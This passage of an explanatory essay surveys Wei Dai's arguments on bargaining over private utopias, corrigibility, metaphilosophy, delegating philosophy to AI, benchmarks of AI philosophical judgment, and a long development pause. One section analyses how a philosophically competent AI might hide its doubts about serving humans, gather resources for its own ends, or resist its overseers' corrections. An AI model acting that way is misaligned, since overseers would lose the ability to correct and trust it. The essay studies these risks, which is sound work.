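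This answers much of Dai's question about victims who are already alive. But it gives no say to people the AI creates later, and these are the people a suffering-focused critic has most reason to fear for. Kosoy accepted that someone could still create low-status people to dominate, and that this could be bad, but preferred it to paperclips.

People would also have an incentive to lie about what they want. Kosoy suggested giving each person an AI lawyer to state their preferences as effectively as possible. Dai replied that a lawyer would gain by claiming that its client finds some tolerable outcomes worse than death, because that would rule out those outcomes and might force a better offer. If enough lawyers did this, no acceptable agreement would be left, so there must be some chance that everyone dies. Kosoy conceded that the solution was "not very satisfactory" and listed alternatives,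 such as reliable lie detectors or learning people's values from behaviour that predates the AI.

### Midway on a logarithmic scale

Even if the bargain holds, Dai guessed that a world of private utopias would lie about midway between paperclips and an actual utopia on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps multiply the value by the same factor. If a utilitarian values a paperclip future at 1 unit and the best possible future at a trillion (10¹²), the midpoint is a million (10⁶).

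Private utopias worth a million units are a million times better than paperclips, but only a millionth as good as the best possible future. On the linear scale that utilitarians use, they are almost indistinguishable from extinction. A utilitarian who maximizes expected value would give up guaranteed private utopias for a two-in-a-million chance of the best future, with paperclips otherwise, because that gamble is worth about two million units.

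Kosoy did not see why this should trouble anyone else. Most people are not utilitarians, and she expected a utilitarian superintelligence to kill her and everyone she loves so it could use their atoms for happier minds. Dai was not a utilitarian either, but thought there was a significant chance that something like utilitarianism was right, and wanted a future that would not be a huge disappointment under whatever values Dai eventually settled on. Kosoy was fairly sure her values were close enough to most people's for a compromise to be better than a fight, and if most people turned out to be utilitarians, the compromise would reflect that.

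The disagreement is about whether people's values are already formed. If they are, as Kosoy believes, bargaining can start now and a utilitarian has no special claim on the result. If people form their values by different processes, some by philosophy and some by competing for status, an early bargain could lock in the results of whichever process was more common. Kosoy said that if AI disrupts reflection, the problem already arises when aligning an AI with one person, and should be studied in that case first. Dai found that reasonable.

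Carlsmith later described a momentum in thinking about AI risk towards treating more and more agents, including humans, as "misaligned", meaning that one should not trust them to optimize the universe hard according to their values on reflection. Dai fears that many humans are misaligned in this sense. Someone who distrusts everyone else's reflection may be tempted to take control of the future, but Dai said the aim was to help people reflect better, including with AI, rather than to wage war on the majority.

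Another commenter thought Dai was assuming that the outcome would be fixed soon after powerful AI arrived. The commenter argued that people who kept their autonomy could change their minds, and might move gradually from poor private utopias to something close to the utilitarian ideal, perhaps after asking the AI what was morally right or sampling the alternative. Dai answered with the example of the person who asks for fewer doubts, who could still change their mind but might not want to. The commenter had no reason to think this couldn't happen. The commenter's optimism also relied on strong beliefs that wellbeing is objective and measurable and that an advanced AI would discover this.

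### Is there a basin of attraction around human values?

In a follow-up, *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Dai asked whether people who start with distorted values would tend to correct them. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system ends up in the same place, just as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. If there were a broad basin around a person's true values, even quite bad starting values would lead to them.

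The term came from Christiano's case for corrigible AI, meaning AI that helps its overseer correct it. An agent that has a distorted copy of the overseer's preferences will normally pass the distortion on to any agent it builds. A corrigible agent that knows those preferences only roughly still knows that the overseer would like it to have a better approximation, so it helps to improve the approximation, and its designers only need to start close enough.

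Dai objects that the overseer and the AI together also form an agent, which may have a distorted version of the overseer's true values (assuming that people can be wrong about their values at all). The overseer may give too much weight to a current religion or ideology, or have preferences that shape later ones badly, such as liking advisers who agree or awarding status for moral certainty. People may also make innocent mistakes about new dangers, such as misjudging which exotic experiences or changes to their own minds are safe. A corrigible AI could perfectly correct its model of such a person without fixing any of these problems. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* argues that an AI close enough to alignment will want to help and should converge to full alignment with human values, but this argument concerns errors in the AI, not in the people it learns from.

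If there is a broad basin of attraction around human values, corrigibility loses some of its special appeal, because an AI that tried to learn human values in full and act on them could also start slightly wrong and correct itself. Dai concluded that people persuaded by Christiano's argument should perhaps pay more attention to other approaches.

One commenter guessed that the basin is broad if people are careful enough. Mistakes about general principles of reasoning are less likely than mistakes about particular values, and someone with decent principles can use them to find errors, including errors in the principles themselves. If the process starts close enough, it removes mistakes faster than it adds them. Dai asked how likely humanity was to be that careful when, on a generous estimate, the equivalent of three full-time people were studying these questions in relation to AI. If Storr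 is right, this condition is even harder to meet, because a group that rewards certainty punishes the habit of looking for errors in one's own views.

The researcher davidad thought such distortions would be existential disasters only if they became locked in, and read Christiano as saying that corrigibility guards against this. Dai saw no argument that it does. A corrigible AI could lock in its overseer's bad preferences, whereas people might be able to inspect what a value-learning AI had learned, see that it was unsafe and intervene. Inspection would help only if the inspectors recognized a bad preference that they may share.

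Human values might also have several stable outcomes. Another commenter noted that people would correct the AI while the AI shaped the society that raised the next generation, and said they would be astonished if such a complex process had only one stable outcome over many generations. It could reach a state that horrifies us but that nobody living in it wants to change, such as a population wired for constant pleasure. The commenter suggested that when several outcomes are possible, the AI should steer towards one where humans could still survive as hunter-gatherers. This test would rule out the pleasure-wired population but not a society of hardy fanatics.

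### Have people's moral views been converging?

The basin concerns whether one person or overseer would recover from error, but CEV also requires different people to agree. A commenter on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* expects a lot of agreement on important questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, because human brains are very similar and moral views have already converged a lot.

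Attitudes to slavery are a good example of convergence, but history alone doesn't show that reasoning caused it. The philosopher Michael Huemer has treated the long movement towards liberal values as evidence that people are discovering moral truths. In Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue, one speaker answers with the economist Robin Hanson's observation that one of the two main factors on which national values differ correlates strongly with national wealth. The dialogue compares this to fashion. The rich stopped wearing ornate clothes because the middle class could now afford them, not because anyone had discovered that plain clothes were correct.

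A correlation with wealth does not rule out reasoning as a cause of convergence, since richer people may also have more schooling and more time to think. But if wealth itself causes much of the convergence, past convergence is weak evidence that extrapolated values would converge. CEV imagines people who know more and think faster, not people who are richer, and a designer who also made them richer would be choosing which values came out.

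## Why does Dai want metaphilosophy solved first, and could AI do that work?

To tell whether people turned against slavery because they reasoned well or because they grew richer, someone would need to know what good moral reasoning is. Dai thinks nobody understands this well enough to build it into an AI. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), he wrote that making an AI friendly to humans seemed to require either solving most of the open problems in philosophy or solving metaphilosophy, and doing so within decades. He wasn't optimistic, but he thought metaphilosophy might be slightly easier, or at least that people had put less effort into it.

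### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Dai's 2019 post *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* gives the reasoning behind this. In steps, it runs roughly as follows.

1. A good long-term future depends on getting many philosophical questions right, such as which minds matter morally.
2. Humans find these questions very hard, and have worked on some of them for thousands of years without settling them.
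3. A powerful AI, or a civilization of humans and AIs, that acts on wrong answers would probably waste most of what the future could have been worth.
4. So even if everything else about AI goes well, the future will probably go badly unless there is some reliable way to reach the right answers.

Dai at first saw three such ways. People could solve the important problems in advance and program in the solutions. They could solve metaphilosophy and program that in, so that the AI could solve the problems itself. Or the AI could learn philosophical reasoning from humans, or consult simulated humans. Other people later suggested two more, which made Dai slightly more optimistic. Humanity could agree to halt technological progress after developing AI but before colonizing space, and spend thousands or even millions of years reflecting. Or AIs could remain correctable by their users, and users who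 care about philosophy could have their AIs protect them and their share of the universe until they find the answers. This last approach requires enough users who care about philosophy, and Dai doubts that most people want to reflect.

Step 3 is open to challenge. One of Dai's critics thinks that philosophy and politics together could secure 80% to 90% of the future's value far more easily than all of it, partly because people with different moral views can trade. But that estimate depends on our already knowing roughly what is valuable. If insects or computer programs turned out to matter morally, and nobody bargained on their behalf, even a smooth trade could miss most of the value.

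### A slow method for unfamiliar questions

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2019) starts by describing philosophy as what people do with confusing questions they have no established method for answering. Dai connects this to distributional shift. A machine learning system extrapolates more or less at random when it meets an unfamiliar case. Humans sometimes notice that a case is unfamiliar and feel confused, for example when they ask whether it is worse to torture one person or to put a speck of dust in the eyes of a vast number of people. Philosophical reasoning may then let them extend their judgments in a principled way.

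A commenter suggested a simple explanation for the confusion. An agent that updates its beliefs by probability theory will be nearly certain that a coin always lands heads after seeing it do so 1,000 times. A single tail makes the agent much less sure how the coin behaves, so the agent benefits from exploring before it bets again. This explains well why a mind would stop and think, but not how it should think about a question that more coin tosses can't answer.

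It seems to Dai that philosophy may be able to solve any kind of problem, but that it is painfully slow. A person can spend a lifetime on one question without gaining much confidence in an answer. This would explain why unfamiliar situations are still dangerous for humans, even though philosophy gives them a general way to handle such situations. It also explains why people have got the most out of philosophy by using it to find faster methods. For example, they developed the scientific method and logic instead of settling each scientific question or theorem by philosophical argument. Solving metaphilosophy would apply this strategy to philosophy itself.

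Mathematics has a faster method of settling disputes than philosophy does. Anyone can check each step of a proof, so a proof can settle a dispute, perhaps after a round or two of finding and fixing mistakes. In philosophy, every argument may meet a counterargument, and there may be no limit to how many rounds a debate can take.

Dai compares this to a machine described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard idealized model of a computer, writes its answer and stops. Schmidhuber's general Turing machine can change what it has written. It counts as solving a problem if it makes only finitely many changes and ends up with the right answer, even if it never stops running.

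Suppose a machine has to determine whether a certain computer program will ever finish. It writes "no" and starts running the program. If the program finishes, the machine changes its answer to "yes" and leaves it there. Its final answer is always right, but someone who sees "no" after a million steps cannot tell whether that answer is final. No ordinary Turing machine can answer this question for every program, so this may be the best available method for some problems.

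Philosophers, similarly, can keep changing their minds as new arguments appear, and never know when they have reached the final answer. But nobody has shown that philosophy is certain to end on the truth, as the machine in the example is. If reflection diverges, as under position 5 in Dai's list of metaethical views, there may be no final answer.

Someone who depended on such a machine would try to find out how it works and make copies. If they couldn't, they would guard it. For philosophy, Dai takes guarding to mean halting technological progress, or having AIs take their goals from simulated humans in a safe environment. The remaining option is to train a machine learning system to imitate the original.

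### What imitation might miss

To explain why imitation is difficult, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas and arguments, judging them, and letting past ideas change how one proposes and judges new ones.

Of the things philosophers do, judging arguments looks the easiest to imitate. A designer might train a model to rate arguments as a good philosopher would, then search for the arguments it rates highest. But this replaces the philosopher's way of proposing ideas with a search, and leaves out how a philosopher's thinking changes during the work. Dai cannot see how anyone could be confident that this would be safe, especially in the long run. One danger is that the search would find arguments that are persuasive but wrong. Yet Dai also thinks the missing activities are very hard, perhaps impossible, to capture with machine learning, because there are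 too few examples of people proposing new philosophical ideas and training data cannot directly record changes in how a philosopher thinks.

The point about proposing ideas has held up less well than the point about change. Language models have since learned from an enormous amount of written philosophy and can produce new arguments on request, though it is less clear whether they propose the ones that matter. But a book usually records its author's conclusions, and seldom how writing it changed the author's sense of what a good argument is.

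Dai's preferred solution is to understand philosophy, including what people are doing or should be doing when they do it, at least as well as we understand mathematics or science. Dai thinks our understanding of science still has gaps, so even that standard might be too low. In a more recent comment, Dai added that the account of how to reflect would have to be so convincing that everyone ended up agreeing with it.

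A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* thought that solving metaphilosophy first gets the order wrong. People could walk long before they could program a robot to walk, and add long before they could specify an algorithm for addition. Similarly, philosophers would first have to solve many particular problems, then notice that a few techniques had solved most of them, and then find reasons to trust those techniques on new problems. Dai replied that humans can already do the equivalent of walking, only very slowly. He also thought that a general class of problems may be easier to understand than a particular problem in it, since an AI with a good decision theory could solve a complex decision problem that its programmers barely understood. That is true, but the example assumes a good decision theory, and by Dai's own account nobody has fully solved that problem either. Dai thought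 the two positions were close. The commenter's route seems more natural, which makes a quick solution less likely.

Dai described work on metaphilosophy as having a small chance of a large benefit, and told another commenter that he had never meant to suggest that anyone would solve it before building human-level AI. He still thought someone should try, because failed attempts would be evidence that the problem is hard. Without such evidence, he didn't know how to persuade people to accept a sacrifice as great as stopping technological progress.

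### Handing the question to an AI

A 2023 reply to Dai argues that if an intent-aligned AI is at least as good at metaethics as the people now worrying about it, those people can leave metaethics to the AI. A user who tells it to maximize ethical goodness doesn't need a finished theory of goodness. If asked a moment later, the user would agree that goodness may include things they haven't thought of, and would deny that it includes favours for their friends. An AI that followed the user's intention would respect both answers. The reply concedes that the user might be selfish, or that weaker AIs might already have warped what people intend. Its deliberately silly example is an AI-powered advertising campaign so persuasive that anyone put in charge would order the AI to fill the universe with Coca-Cola.

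This argument depends mostly on the words "at least as good". An AI that follows the user's intention has the right question but not necessarily the ability to answer it. According to the reply, GPT-4 could already describe fairly accurately what kind of world most people want, but that requires understanding views people already hold, and Dai is worried about questions on which they have no settled view. People who try to hand these questions to an AI may also have to address them themselves. One commenter imagined building an AI to explain what conscious experience is. To keep that AI under control, its builders would have to specify human values, which might require them to say something about conscious experience.

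In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai describes how four unnamed acquaintances in AI safety see the problem, and does not find their views reassuring. One expects the first human-level AI to gain a large lead, scan human brains into computers and then leave philosophy to the scanned people. Another is fairly sure of having an easy solution but has been too busy to publish it. A third keeps metaphilosophy in the back of their mind while working on other things, and the last thinks it is important but is better suited to intent alignment.

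A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposed a way to tell whether delegation was working. Researchers would build increasingly good models of philosophical reasoning and compare them with one another and with protected groups of human thinkers. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could choose an action that most of the models approved. The models' answers could differ, as long as each model rated the others' answers as acceptable and not disastrous.

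Dai replied that this might work but would be much riskier than understanding philosophy or giving the best philosophers and AI researchers a safe place to think without time pressure. The models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody had noticed yet and so nobody would know to test for.

To use invented numbers, suppose ten models each give a wrong answer to 5% of questions. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong about the same question is 0.05 to the power of 10, or about one in ten trillion. If they all learned from the same books and share the same blind spot, the chance is 5%, and their unanimous agreement on those questions would be almost no evidence that they were right. Human philosophers may share blind spots too. One commenter noted that "justified true belief" had passed for a definition of knowledge for some 2,300 years before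 the philosopher Edmund Gettier found counterexamples.

### Is the goal too broad?

A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* called metaphilosophy "so hopelessly broad" that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem will reach it. The commenter argued that people are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning and need constant correction from the world. In this view, just as physicists build particle accelerators to get evidence about fundamental questions, would-be philosophers should build companies and institutions, which force them to find out where they are wrong. The commenter also doubted that there is a right way to do philosophy, any more than there are right preferences.

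Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had ever clarified by building a company. The commenter replied that it had made their own values and practical decisions much less confused. Building a company is a good way to work on questions where failure is visible, but a mistake about whether insects matter produces no visible failure. Dai accepted that there may be no correct way to do philosophy and wished that more people would study the possibility. Another commenter thought this possibility made the work urgent, because if there is no right method for an AI to discover, people must decide which methods they endorse before they delegate to agents smarter than themselves.

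A related criticism is that Dai may be mistaking indecision for uncertainty. Someone uncertain about a question with a true answer should look for more evidence, whereas someone torn between incompatible ways of reasoning, none of them objectively correct, has to choose one. The two states can feel the same. If much of philosophy is of the second kind, research on metaphilosophy might help people understand their options without determining which one to take.

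Other critics see no need for special methods. One argued that philosophy is a human practice like any other, so a general theory of what makes practices good or bad would cover it. Such a theory could be used to improve itself in stages, as programmers use an early version of a compiler (a program that translates code for a machine) to build a better one. Another thought that AI philosophy that only looks good is one case of a general problem, that training rewards whatever pleases the human judges. An AI could produce attractive but harmful economic policies in the same way. If so, it would make more sense to work on rewarding honesty and competence in general.

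Dai told the first of these critics that he wanted to know how philosophical reasoning should ideally work, because humans do a lot of bad philosophy and often fail to recognize good philosophy. His example was Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take either a closed box or both that box and a clear one holding $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if a very reliable predictor predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Many professional philosophers would take both boxes, which Dai considers a mistake. They argue that the money is already in place, so taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed box.

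The example supports Dai's point in a way he may not have intended. A theory of good philosophy that implied people should take one box would look right to Dai and wrong to those philosophers, and neither side could appeal to a neutral test. Training AI on human approval causes problems in other fields too, but they are unusually bad in philosophy. In economic policy, later unemployment or inflation figures can sometimes show that advice merely sounded good.

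### A conflict between alignment and competence

Apart from a pause in AI development, Dai's main hope had been for AIs that were both aligned with humans and good at philosophy. In December 2025 he came to suspect a further obstacle, that these two goals conflict.

Metaethics is unsolved, so a competent thinker should be uncertain about it. But several plausible positions imply that an AI should not always serve humans. If moral realism is true, the AI should perhaps follow the moral facts when humans depart from them. If an agent's real values are the ones it would reach in reflective equilibrium, the AI has real values of its own, and they may not match anyone else's. A competent AI would therefore give some weight to the possibility that serving humans is wrong. Dai thinks a wise human in this position would gather generally useful resources, avoid possible moral catastrophes, and decide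 how to use the resources after solving moral philosophy. A wise AI would seemingly do the same on its own behalf.

Training an AI to be aligned would then penalize some of its better reasoning. Dai suggests that the AI might settle on a strong form of moral anti-realism, because that view leaves the least room for thinking that serving humans is a mistake. It might instead say it is uncertain about metaethics in general but never apply that uncertainty to its own values. Or it might keep its doubts and hide them. Corrigibility raises a similar problem, since an AI that understood philosophy better than its overseers would often have to accept "corrections" that it had good reason to think were wrong.

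The argument depends on an AI's philosophical beliefs being able to affect what it wants, which Dai thinks is true of current designs. It also depends on a quick inference that an AI that doubts its values would stop deferring to humans. A doctor who is unsure whether morality is objective still treats patients, and an AI that doubted its own values might conclude that leaving humans in charge was the safest way to keep options open. That would make the conflict milder, but training that rewarded certainty would still put pressure on the AI's reasoning.

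One commenter replied that the work could be divided among different systems. Some could research philosophy without regarding themselves as agents whose conduct was in question. Others could use the findings to plan on behalf of people and institutions, and simple tools that need no philosophical competence could follow instructions. The commenter was unsure whether Dai's conflict would reappear. It probably would in part. A research system that never has to decide how it should act has less reason to distort its conclusions, but the planning systems would still have to decide whether to accept an argument that their own clients are mistaken. People would also need to recognize good philosophy in order to train the research system.

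### What current AI can do

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published an interview called *Could AI help solve philosophy*. In it, Dai and Fin Moorhouse discussed whether AI's ability in philosophy and strategy must lag dangerously behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science.

AI is very strong in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. AI does much worse at a task with no such clear test of success. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the benchmark kept only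 labels in which they reported strong confidence. On the resulting 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

Guessing would score about 50%. With 92 pairs, chance alone can easily move a score by five percentage points, so 60% is only modest evidence of skill.

This tests research judgment, not philosophy. It also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, and a commenter on *TASTE* doubted that the conditions gave either humans or models enough resources to form a considered opinion. Even so, the contrast with mathematics fits Dai's view that AI advances fastest where people can check the answers.

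*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents three benchmarks that come closer to philosophy. They test the kind of argument used in philosophy and in forecasting the future of AI, where practical feedback is scarce. Such tests could show whether models argue as well as the people who set the standard, but they would be less informative about a model that argued better. Forethought has discussed whether anyone could tell if an AI were superhuman at philosophy.

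The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, calls the lack of verifiable answers the biggest part of the challenge, but gives reasons to think that AI philosophy could still turn out well. The TASTE results don't rule this out, but they make it unwise to assume that an AI able to prove hard theorems will be equally good at judging arguments that nobody can check.

### A pause of decades

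Dai argued in 2025 that without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades, people would probably fail to solve at least one of several problems that remain even if AI never seizes control. Treating AIs well may require understanding consciousness. Advanced AI may concentrate power in ways that no policy can prevent. Defending people against AI manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy, and Dai's comparison with metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics suggests that this would take at least several decades.

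He also worried that if a movement formed to work on these problems without admitting early on that it might not finish in time, its members would come to depend on their proposed solutions for income and status, and would find it harder to support a pause later.

The length of the pause matters because solving alignment quickly could make the other problems worse, as Dai pointed out in 2023 in the discussion under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*. Most campaigns for a pause ask companies to wait until somebody solves alignment. If that happened quickly, development would resume and leave little time for anything else. A pause meant to leave time for philosophy would need a different condition for ending, which is hard to write because nobody knows when philosophical work is done.

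Some commenters on the 2025 argument thought decades would be too short, because people have struggled with some of these problems for centuries. Dai's comparison with metaethics gives them some support, since philosophers have worked on it for much longer than a few decades without agreeing. Another commenter was certain that governments would never agree to a useful pause, and that developers would go ahead without solving anything. The claim about governments is a guess about politics, and even if it is correct, it doesn't make the philosophical problems easier. A pause would also help only if people used the time, and in 2023 Dai could find virtually nobody else interested in metaphilosophy.
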